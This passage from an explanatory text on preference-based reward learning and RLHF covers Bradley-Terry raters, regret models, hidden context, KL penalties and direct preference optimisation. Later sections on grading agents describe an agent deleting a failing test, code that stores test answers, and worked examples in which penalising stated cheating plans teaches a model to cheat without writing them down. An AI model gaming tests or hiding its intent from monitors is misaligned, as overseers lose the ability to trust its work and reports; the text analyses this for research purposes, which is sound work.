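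If a rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, w can be estimated from how often the rater makes errors. The rater picks the safe outcome over the gain about once in 8,100 comparisons if w is 9, and about once in 60,000 if w is 11. No designer will collect enough data to tell these apart. If raters also answer at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they choose the gain 94.99 per cent of the time if w is 9 and 95.00 per cent if w is 11. It would be much easier to estimate w by asking raters to choose between the safe option and the gamble itself. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles determine returns up to a constant and a positive scale factor, even if raters make no mistakes.

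### When the constant decides the task

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. A 3-step route has a return of −3, and a 10-step route has a return of −10. Adding 2 to every step's reward leaves every comparison of equal-length clips unchanged, but the returns become +3 and +10, so the longer route now has the higher return, and never reaching the goal has a higher return still.

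If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every return and so has no effect. It matters when the agent can shorten or prolong an episode.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, and they shift the rewards to average zero. In the example with two routes, this would make every step worth 0, and the robot would have no reason to hurry. Their own tasks avoided the problem because they had removed all variable-length episodes to keep the endings from giving away the goal. In the robotics tasks, they replaced early endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or a game ended, so it treated play as one continuous episode. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may fix episode length so often partly because the standard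 method performs poorly on variable-length tasks. In their own grid worlds, where episodes could end early, the method failed badly until they added a workaround.

Another approach is to add a preference for some reward functions over others. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train a simulated robot to drive to a goal past obstacles. Because comparisons don't uniquely identify the reward for each step, they penalise large rewards and sudden changes between steps. The penalty on size pulls the level of the rewards towards zero. Because it uses squared rewards, it also favours spreading a reward over several steps. Ten steps worth 1 each have squares that add up to 10, while one step worth 10 has a square of 100. If a rater rejected a clip because of one near miss, the penalty pushes the model towards giving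 the surrounding steps some of the low reward too. They give the penalty a small weight and add the learned reward to a handwritten one, which has a large bonus for reaching the goal and large penalties for crashing. The handwritten part rewards the robot for finishing even if the learned part has the wrong level.

### Judging what happened or how well the agent acted

So far, the raters have compared partial returns, the sums of the rewards inside each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people don't judge clips this way. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible play. Let V\*(s) be the return that the best policy would earn from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ that goes from s₀ to s_k is

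$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_k)\Big].$$

A clip's regret is the value of its starting position minus the sum of the reward the agent collected and the value of the position it reached. The probability of preferring one clip is again a logistic function of a difference, now between the two clips' regrets instead of their partial returns.

Suppose a robot earns −1 per step and starts five steps from its goal, so the starting state is worth −5. In the first clip, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends in a state worth −3. In the second, it takes two steps away and ends in a state worth −7. Both clips earn −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. The regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that raters will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

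Knox and colleagues also describe two clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall and one of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has not yet hit the wall, but most people would probably prefer the second.

When outcomes depend on chance, the regret model compares the expected value of each action with that of the best action available. Buying a lottery ticket therefore has positive regret even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. Christiano and colleagues asked their raters to judge outcomes, telling them to pick the clip "in which better things happen".

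### What each model can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that the best policies can be identified from unlimited comparisons if raters choose based on regret. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the optimal clips rank highest. These clips show which actions are best in each state, so any reward function that reproduces the ranking has the same best policies. The proof holds whether or not raters make mistakes, as long as lower regret makes a clip more likely to be chosen.

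The partial-return model has no such guarantee in three settings. If raters make no mistakes, their choices may not reveal the sizes of the rewards, as in the gamble. If episodes can vary in length, the choices don't determine the constant. If the clips are one step long, the choices give no information about the discount factor γ, which can change the best policy.

These results don't contradict those of Skalse and colleagues, who assume that raters make mistakes in a known way and that γ is given. The regret model also relies on the strong assumption that raters can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that raters with little expertise will be less able to do this. The assumption is awkward if designers are using comparisons because nobody knows how to do the task well.

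### Tests with people

Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to find out how people judge clips. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. In the instructions, reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

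The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 on held-out data, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement over partial return is modest. A model that gave every choice people made a probability of 57 per cent would have a loss of 0.57, and one that gave 54 per cent would have a loss of 0.62. Knox and colleagues also found that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, which the partial-return model can't explain.

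The choice of model made less difference to the resulting policies. When Knox and colleagues trained on about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. The data favored the partial return model, because they included a second batch of comparisons collected only to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model's policies did worse than acting at random.

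The experiment may still overstate how much people care about regret in general. The participants had been taught the true reward and had practised maximising it over whole episodes, so they had good reason to think about where the van was heading. Raters told to ignore everything outside a two-second clip might behave differently.

### An advantage function used as a reward

If people do judge by regret, the standard method is fitting the wrong model. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what it learns in that case. The method fits some function g so that the difference between the sums of g over two clips predicts the raters' choices. If the choices depend on partial return, g approximates the reward. If they depend on regret, g approximates the optimal advantage function,

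$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. For the robot five steps from its goal, a step forwards has an advantage of −1 − 4 + 5 = 0, and a step backwards has an advantage of −1 − 6 + 5 = −2.

Knox and colleagues prove that using A\* as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. No action earns more than 0, so the highest possible return is 0, and the agent gets it by always taking the best action. This is true for any discount factor. When actions have predictable results, A\* is the true reward after potential shaping, with V\* as the function Φ. Using A\* also makes learning easier, because the best action has the highest immediate reward. In tests on 100 grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with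 the learned advantages than with the true reward.

Using a fitted function as the reward is risky because it only approximates A\*, and the comparisons still don't determine the constant added to every step. Suppose the fit adds 1.5. A step forwards now earns 1.5 and a step backwards earns −0.5. Going straight to the goal earns 7.5 in total, but walking back and forth earns 1 per round trip without limit, so the robot never arrives. If the fit adds only 0.9, each round trip loses 0.2 and the robot goes to the goal. In tasks that should continue indefinitely, a constant that is too low instead gives the agent a reason to end the episode.

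Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using artificial preferences based on regret. They compared agents that maximised the total of the fitted function with agents that took the action with the highest fitted value in each state, a choice the constant cannot affect. The two did equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted the better method from whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop and whether the best policy ended the episode. Mistaking an advantage for a reward therefore often does little damage, at least in small environments.

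Designers can reduce the risk by including clips that continue after the episode ends, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. Adding a constant to the ordinary steps would then change the comparison between a clip that ends early and one that doesn't. In the experiments, the extra steps brought the best action's value closer to 0 in most states, but didn't reach it. Subtracting the highest value in each state would make that value exactly 0, but Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if raters were actually judging by partial return. They warn that even with the extra steps, the fitted function often has an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode.

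An advantage function used as a reward can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose a locked door blocks a shortcut, so the robot has to take a longer route. Pushing the door wastes a step and has an advantage of −1, while each step of the longer route has an advantage of 0. If someone unlocks the door, a robot retrained on these values still takes the longer route, although a reward of −1 per step would send it through the door. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that may depend on the state a step leads to. If the raters' choices depend only on the Q-values in one environment, as they do under the regret model, the comparisons leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever another environment behaves differently.

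### Who the rater is

A reward r(o, a) doesn't take the rater as an input, so it gives a step the same value whoever judges it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information, such as a rater's identity or tastes, that affects raters' judgements but is missing from the reward model's input.

Suppose a delivery robot meets people in a corridor and can hurry past, slow down or stop. Half the raters care mostly about speed and the other half about comfort. Every rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own group's values.

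| Behaviour | Value to speed group | Value to comfort group | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry past | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 3 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Stop | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The speed group chooses slowing down over hurrying 27 per cent of the time and the comfort group does so 95 per cent of the time, for an average of 61 per cent. Slowing down is also chosen over stopping 61 per cent of the time on average, and hurrying is chosen over stopping exactly half the time. A model fitted to all the choices together therefore ranks slowing down first and the other two equally, which matches neither group's ranking.

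Pooling produces a reasonable compromise here, but it doesn't always. Suppose hurrying is better than stopping by 3 for 60 per cent of raters and worse by 10 for the other 40 per cent. On average it is worse by 2.2. But each rater has only one vote per comparison, however much they have at stake, so hurrying wins 57 per cent of the comparisons and the fitted reward is 0.29 higher for hurrying than for stopping.

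Distributional preference learning responds to this problem by estimating a distribution of possible values for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, and the designers can then train the policy to avoid options that might be very bad for some people. In the last example, a policy that gave extra weight to the low end of the distribution would not hurry. The paper links hidden context to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to produce content it was trained to refuse. It leaves open when, in theory, the estimated distributions are accurate.

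The pooled choices in the table are exactly what a single group would produce if all its members valued slowing down at 0.45 and the other two options at 0. The designers can't tell a divided group from a nearly indifferent one, however many anonymous comparisons of these three options they collect. A record of which answers came from the same person would help, since somebody who prefers hurrying to slowing down in this example also tends to prefer hurrying to stopping. The designers could then give the model the rater's identity as an input. They would still have to decide whose values the policy should serve, because comparisons of behaviours can't settle that.

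### Raters who change as they watch

The same rater can also judge the same step differently at different times. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who becomes amused, frustrated, or more confident that the text is leading somewhere while reading a chatbot's answer. They write the reward as r(s, u, a), where u is the rater's internal state. The agent never observes u, but the probability of each value of u depends on what has happened so far.

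Kausik and colleagues prove that the agent can replace u with its distribution given the history, without changing the expected return of any policy. The rater's mood is then another case where the reward depends on the whole history. They also prove that a policy without memory can keep falling short of the best policy by a fixed amount per episode, however long it trains. Treating the full history as the state would solve this, but would be very inefficient. Their algorithms are more efficient because they use the fact that the visible part of the environment is still Markov, even though the reward isn't.

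Feedback during the episode can help even more. Kausik and colleagues use the example of a combination lock that clicks after each digit if every digit so far is correct. With four digits and ten options for each, someone who hears the clicks needs at most 40 tries, instead of up to 10,000 without them. A rater who comments on each step of a long proof gives the same kind of help.

This work is largely theoretical and includes no tests with human raters. Most of it also assumes that the history fully determines the rater's internal state, through a rule from a known set of candidates. A rater who is irritable after a bad night's sleep doesn't fit that assumption. If the irritability is unrelated to which clips the rater sees, it only adds noise. But if the clips that tired raters see late at night all come from one version of the policy, the reward model may learn to score that version too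 low.

### Preferences that run in circles

Circular preferences violate transitivity, so no reward function fits them, even one that takes the whole history as input.

A sensible rule can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a rater compares routes of 10, 12 and 14 minutes, where the slower routes are safer. The rater picks the safer route if the difference is less than three minutes and the faster one otherwise. The 12-minute route then beats the 10-minute route, the 14-minute route beats the 12-minute route, and the 10-minute route beats the 14-minute route. A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle even if no member's preferences do. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

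When each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three routes the same score, so it predicts 50 per cent for every pair even though the rater's choices are completely predictable. More data or a larger network makes no difference, because any single score per route puts the routes in some order, and no order fits the rater's choices.

Designers can instead train a model to predict which of two behaviours the rater will prefer, without scoring either separately. Since there may be no best behaviour, they look for a policy that wins at least as often as it loses against every other policy. With the three routes, this means choosing each one a third of the time. Against any fixed route, this policy wins a third of the comparisons, loses a third and draws a third. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists for any finite set of options.

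This approach gives up a fixed reward. A route's value now depends on the alternatives it is compared with, which change as the policy trains. Win rates also don't measure how much each rater cares, so they don't help the 40 per cent who strongly object to a hurrying robot.

Another problem arises when both behaviours in each comparison come from policies that are still learning. Kausik and colleagues show that an ordinary algorithm, set to maximise the margin by which one policy beats the other, will pair a good policy with a very bad one. This is bad for people who have to use both, such as chatbot users asked to choose between two replies. Kausik and colleagues instead consider only policies that could still turn out to be the best, and compare the two whose difference is most uncertain.

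Other recent work keeps a single score and tries to learn it more efficiently. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) assumes that raters care about only k of the d features that describe each option. The lowest achievable error with n comparisons is then proportional to k log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log(d/k) is about 46, so learning the score could take far fewer comparisons, though the constants in the two formulas may differ. Methods based on this assumption predicted choices more accurately on artificial data and on comparisons of language-model outputs. But the theory assumes one set of weights for everybody, so hidden context remains a problem.

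Nayak and colleagues ask raters to explain their choices by ticking labels such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and train the model to predict both the labels and the preferences. With 350 comparisons, adding the learned reward to the handwritten one raised the robot's success rate from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent. The baseline had no learned reward, so this gain doesn't show how much the labels contributed. The labels could show that two raters disagree because one cares about clearance and the other about speed, but the model still produces one reward per step, which averages over these differences.

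## What the reward depends on when a language model is fine-tuned

Developers fine-tune language models with RLHF, the same training loop used to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. When the model writes a single reply, the observation is the prompt x (all the text the model receives before replying), and the action is the whole response y. The reward model computes r(x, y). This is an action-observation reward almost by definition, because the episode has only one step, so there are no earlier steps the reward could depend on.

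### What the prompt and the reply leave out

Whether a reply is correct can still depend on facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. Suppose a user asks a model without internet access whether the 8.15 train is running, and the model answers yes. This is true on some days and false on others, when the operator has cancelled the train. The prompt and reply are the same in both cases, so any r(x, y) gives the answer the same reward whether or not it is true.

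This is less of a problem than the mess under the rug. The model can't affect whether the train runs, just as the robot can't influence when guests come, so a reward that averages over the hidden states still ranks policies correctly. If the train runs on 95 per cent of days, and a true answer gets a reward of 1 and a false one 0, then the average reward is 0.95 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no", however often the policy gives either answer. It is harder to get these values from raters, who may know no more about the train than the model does.

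A reply also has effects after the user acts on it. The reward could in principle include the expected value of these effects, but that value can depend on the policy, because users adjust to how reliable a model usually is. Suppose a wrong figure does 1 unit of harm if the user checks it and 10 if they don't. If the model is often wrong and 80 per cent of users check, the expected harm is 2.8. If the model improves and only 20 per cent still check, the expected harm from the same wrong reply to the same prompt is 8.2. A reward fitted before the improvement would penalize the remaining errors too little.

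Raters' choices depend on the text and their mood and, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also on how many examples they have already labelled and how the interface displays the options. Lambert also compares two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. This comparison has no correct answer for the reward model to recover, unlike a question about who is president.

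*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports that raters agreed with each other on 68 per cent of comparisons in one project and 72 per cent in another. If every pair were equally hard, 68 per cent agreement would mean that each rater picks the more popular reply 80 per cent of the time.

### One token at a time

A language model writes its response as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It samples each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. Reinforcement learning can therefore treat each token as an action and the prompt plus the tokens so far as the observation. The reward is r(x, y) for the last token and 0 for every other token.

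The final reward depends on the entire sequence, but the observation does too, so the reward still depends only on the action and observation. This would not be true if the observation were only the latest token, because the same full stop can end a good reply or a bad one.

This arrangement gives the learning algorithm little information about which tokens deserve credit. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) trains a model that can write up to 8,192 tokens per response. One of its methods is GRPO, a standard algorithm that generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the rest of the group's. Every token in a response then gets the same credit. If a response reaches the right answer after a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too, just as irrelevant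 moments in the robot clips were reinforced.

### A training reward that contains the policy

Korbak and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning only maximises r(x, y), the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and cite reports of lost fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Even with a perfect reward, a model asked for a poem about a goldfish would write the same poem every time. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for wanting only the best output in translation, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

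The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is the model before this stage of training. The charge is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

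The constant β sets the price of departing from the reference. Both sums are averages over the policy's own responses, so they can be combined into the average of a single penalised reward:

$$r'_\pi(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Because of the penalty, this reward depends on the prompt, the response, and how likely the current policy is to write that response.

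To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Put this into J. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

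The last sum is the divergence of π from π\*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B. The reference policy produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.5. The numerators are 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.739 for B, which add up to 1.639.

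| Reply | Reward r | Probability at the start | Probability at the optimum | Penalised reward at the start | Penalised reward at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.247 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.451 | 1 | 0.247 |

B's penalised reward falls from 1 to 0.247 during training, although neither the prompt nor the reply has changed. At the optimum, both replies have the same penalised reward, because otherwise the policy could gain by writing the higher-reward reply more often. A policy that always wrote B would get 1 − 0.5 ln 10 = −0.151, which is less than the reference policy's 0.1.

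Although r′ changes with the policy, the learning algorithm can treat it as fixed for one update and recalculate it for the next. The dependence of r′ on π adds only the term −β Σ π ∇ln π to the gradient of J. This term equals −β ∇Σ π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The target π\* also does not change during training, since it depends only on r, β and the reference policy.

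Korbak and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is better described as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They argue that reinforcement learning without the penalty makes a model degenerate, and that some methods that minimise a divergence work about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty, though they are not reinforcement learning. One practical advantage of their description is that designers can choose a target distribution that bans some responses absolutely, for example by setting the probability of every response with a swear word to zero and scaling up the others in proportion. With a finite reward and a positive β, π\* never gives zero probability to anything the reference policy might write.

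The new description changes little for a designer worried about what the reward leaves out, though, because the evidence still comes from r(x, y), which has the same inputs and omits the same things.

Some developers omit the explicit penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the policy usually stays close to its starting point anyway, because training rarely continues until the policy stops changing. Without the penalty, the reward again depends only on the prompt and response, but the trained policy depends on when the developers stop training.

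### Reading a reward off a policy

The rearranged formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. Direct preference optimisation uses this to skip the reward model. It assumes that the policy in training, π, is already optimal for some reward, and substitutes that reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels:

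$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts π directly so that these probabilities match the raters' choices. The algorithm needs no separate reward model and doesn't have to generate responses while it trains.

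In the example, the optimal policy gives B a score of 0.5 ln(0.451/0.1) = 0.753 and A a score of 0.5 ln(0.549/0.9) = −0.247. The difference is 1, as it should be. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model would choose B 73 per cent of the time, and a policy that fits those choices exactly has the probabilities in the table. But if the data contain only a single comparison, in which the rater chose B, the loss keeps falling as A becomes less likely, even after the probability of B passes 0.451.

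The reward in direct preference optimisation can depend only on what the policy receives and writes, because it is computed from the ratio of two probabilities for the same text. A separate reward model can also take inputs that the policy never receives, such as an inspector's findings or the exact state of a simulator. In direct preference optimisation, an inspector's findings can still change which reply a rater prefers, but the fitted reward has to average over them.

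The missing term β ln Z(x) is harmless for single replies, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. In a conversation, however, the model's reply influences what the user writes next. If a designer reuses the fitted scores as rewards and adds them up over several turns, the arbitrary constant attached to each prompt affects the total. If that constant is higher for follow-up questions than for messages that end the conversation, the model can earn more reward by giving incomplete answers.

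### Rewards that depend on the model's other answers

The reward can depend on the policy through a diversity bonus as well as through a KL penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to find paths through graphs whose nodes are the names of things such as birds or fruits. Each route from the start passes through a single category. One version of their GRPO training generates four paths per graph and gives each a bonus equal to the share of the other three that use entirely different categories. A path through birds therefore has an expected bonus of 0.1 if the policy goes through birds 90 per cent of the time, and 0.75 if it does so 25 per cent of the time. The bonus substantially increased the variety of routes, a property of the policy that can't be measured by scoring a single answer.

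They compare GRPO with self-distillation, which supplies feedback on every token. A copy of the model receives a correct answer in its prompt and acts as the teacher. The student, which isn't given the answer, learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. This avoids spreading a single score over thousands of tokens, but it replaces the reward with a measure of how much a sample correct answer raises the model's own probability of the response.

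If the reference policy writes one correct answer three times as often as another, a check that gives every correct answer a reward of 1 leaves the ratio at 3 to 1 in the optimal policy, because the reward multiplies both probabilities by the same exp(1/β). Self-distillation with a KL penalty multiplies the ratio by exp(Δ/(1 + β)), where Δ is how much more the sample answers raise the log-probability of the common answer than that of the rare one. With Δ = 1 and β = 1, the ratio rises to 4.9. The samples are usually common answers, so they tend to raise the log-probability of other common answers more than that of rare ones.

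The experiments fit this account. Self-distillation did well when the model had one attempt at each graph, but further attempts solved few additional graphs. It failed completely on harder graphs, where the researchers had cut the routes to one of two targets. These results come from one small model, with three training runs per method, although further attempts also added little on four sets of science questions.

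### What to show the grader of an agent

An agent that uses tools takes many steps, such as searching the web, running commands and editing files. Each result becomes part of the text it reads before choosing its next action. The designers have to decide how much of the record of actions and results to pass to the grader, the program or model that computes the reward.

Suppose an agent's task is to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests, but the agent deletes the failing test instead.

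| What the grader receives | What it can tell about the deleted test | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Nothing, if the agent reports only that all tests pass | Whether the report is true |
| Tool outputs | That 11 tests ran where there had been 12 | Why the number changed |
| Files changed | Which test is gone | Actions that left no trace in the files, such as sending data elsewhere |
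| Reasoning text | Perhaps that the agent meant to avoid fixing the bug | Anything the agent did without writing about it |

Adding the list of changed files is enough to distinguish a deleted test from a real repair. A complete record would distinguish more cases, but for a learned grader it has the same drawback as a wider window of frames.

The reward needn't depend on everything the agent writes. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trains Google's Gemma 2 models on noughts and crosses and on simple games of chance, where the model repeatedly chooses one of several buttons with unknown payoffs. At each step the model receives instructions and a window of recent moves and rewards, then writes up to 256 tokens, including some reasoning and a line that names its action. A short program extracts the action, and the game returns a reward for it. If the program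 finds no valid action, it plays a random one and subtracts 5 from the reward.

The game's reward therefore depends on the reasoning only through the action it leads to. The subtraction of 5 depends only on whether the program can read the action, and the KL penalty covers every token, including the reasoning. When the program has to play at random, the same text can earn different rewards because the model didn't choose the action.

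A grader can't judge the reasoning instead of the action, because a model can reason correctly and then not act on it. In tests before this training, 87 per cent of the models' explanations were correct. Even after a correct explanation, the models took the greedy action, the best of the few they had already tried, 64 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards narrowed this gap between reasoning and action.

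### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

A grader that penalises stated plans to cheat rewards the policy for no longer cheating, but also for no longer writing down the plan. This is the argument for withholding the policy's reasoning from the grader, even though it could reveal cheating.

We can compare these using the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes 40 per cent of the tests and earns 0.4, while cheating passes them all and earns 1. Before training, the model tries honestly 70 per cent of the time, cheats and states the plan in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and cheats without stating it 5 per cent of the time. A grader with access to the reasoning gives 0 to every stated plan to cheat. A grader with access to the changed files gives 0 to all cheating, if we generously assume that cheating always shows there. With β = 0.5,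 the optimal policies are as follows.

| Behaviour | Before training | Grader receives test results only | Grader also receives reasoning | Grader also receives changed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 70% | 41% | 72% | 84% |
| Cheats and states the plan | 25% | 49% | 11% | 13% |
| Cheats without stating it | 5% | 10% | 17% | 3% |

Passing the reasoning to the grader reduces the cheating rate from 59 to 28 per cent. But someone who monitors the reasoning would find only 40 per cent of the cheating, compared with 83 per cent when the grader received only test results. With a weaker KL penalty (β = 0.2), the grader that receives reasoning produces a policy that cheats 60 per cent of the time and states its plan in only 3 per cent of those cases.

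When the grader receives the changed files, the agent cheats less, and stated plans to cheat remain five times as common as unstated ones because both kinds of cheating get the same reward. If designers can recognise cheating from the agent's actions, they have little reason to penalise its written reasoning. Otherwise, withholding that reasoning from the grader is worthwhile only if somebody reads it and acts on it, for instance by repairing the task.

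OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run can continue, and offers initial guidelines for the documentation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. They also recommend cleaning the training data with AI agents and manual review, and tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) favours candid reasoning because a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

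The guideline is a recommendation about training practice, and the table's percentages come from invented starting values, so neither shows how much difference withholding reasoning makes in a real run. Withholding the reasoning from the grader also doesn't fully separate it from the reward, because the final score reinforces every token that preceded it, including the reasoning. If a grader marks down replies that admit to a shortcut, and models that plan a shortcut openly are more likely to admit it, training will make open plans rarer even though the grader never receives them.

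### Preference models, written criteria and tests

Besides a learned preference model, designers can use another language model to grade responses against written criteria, or a program to check the result.

| Source of reward | What it can use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preference model | The text that designers pass to it | Facts outside that text, and facts that never changed a rater's choice |
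| Language-model judge with written criteria | The same text, the criteria, and perhaps a reference answer or search results | Whatever the criteria omit, and errors the judge can't detect |
| Programmatic check | The part of the result that the program reads or runs | Everything the program doesn't measure |

Written criteria make the designers' intentions easier to inspect and change. If they want every figure in a report to cite a source, they can add that requirement to the criteria without collecting new comparisons. However, the judge can apply a criterion only if its input includes the necessary information. It can tell from the report whether a figure cites a source, but it needs the source itself to check whether it supports the figure.

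The judge is still a trained network, so the designers know the criteria but not exactly how the judge will apply them. A judge built from the same model as the policy may also share the policy's mistakes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute part of the loss of variety under self-distillation to the teacher having the same biases as the student. Their teacher doesn't score answers against criteria, so this is only a reason for caution about judges.

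Programmatic checks restore a known reward function in the stronger sense that the designers have the formula itself. A program can compare a final number with the right answer, replay a game, or run unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Research involving the large laboratories uses such checks. Schmied and colleagues, who did part of their work at Google DeepMind, take the reward from the game. Nicolicioiu and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, use a checker that marks each answer right or wrong.

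A check can also use information that the policy doesn't have. Unit tests may be hidden from the model, just as the Atari software read the score from memory that the agent couldn't see. When a language model acts as an agent, a test that runs after the last step examines the files themselves, however the agent describes them in its final answer. The reward then depends on the state as well as on the text.

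Automatic checks are also easy to repeat. Rawat uses the phrase "simulator omnipotence" for the position of researchers who can generate millions of trajectories with almost no extra effort. Researchers lost this advantage when they relied on human comparisons, and an automatic check restores it for any task where a program can detect success.

But designers usually want more than a program that passes the check. Suppose a model asked to write a function produces a general solution 20 per cent of the time, a program that only stores the answers to the tests 2 per cent of the time, and a failing program otherwise. If the reward for passing is 1 and β is 0.2, the optimal policy writes a general solution 89 per cent of the time and stored answers 9 per cent of the time. The measured pass rate rises from 22 to 98 per cent, but programs that are useless outside the tests also become more than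 four times as common, even though the check correctly identifies which programs pass.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness. If the checker reads only the chosen letter, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Designers can ask for a written derivation and have a judge score it, but the judge's part of the reward is no longer a known function.

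Once someone notices an error in the reward, it is easier to correct if the reward is a known function. The designers can add a test with new inputs, run it on every program that earned a reward, and count how many fail. With a preference model, they would have to write new comparisons that expose the error, retrain the network, and check whether it learned the intended distinction or another that fits the same examples.

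## Maximising a learned reward and noticing when it stops tracking the goal

When designers write a reward formula themselves, its output is correct by definition in every situation, even if they later regret their choice. A reward model learned from human comparisons is only an estimate. The comparisons support its output for behaviour similar to what the raters compared, but for anything else the output is an unchecked extrapolation.

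A policy that maximises the learned reward produces more of whatever the reward model scores highly. This includes good behaviour and behaviour the reward model overrates, and the overrated share can grow as training continues.

### A reward model with almost no error

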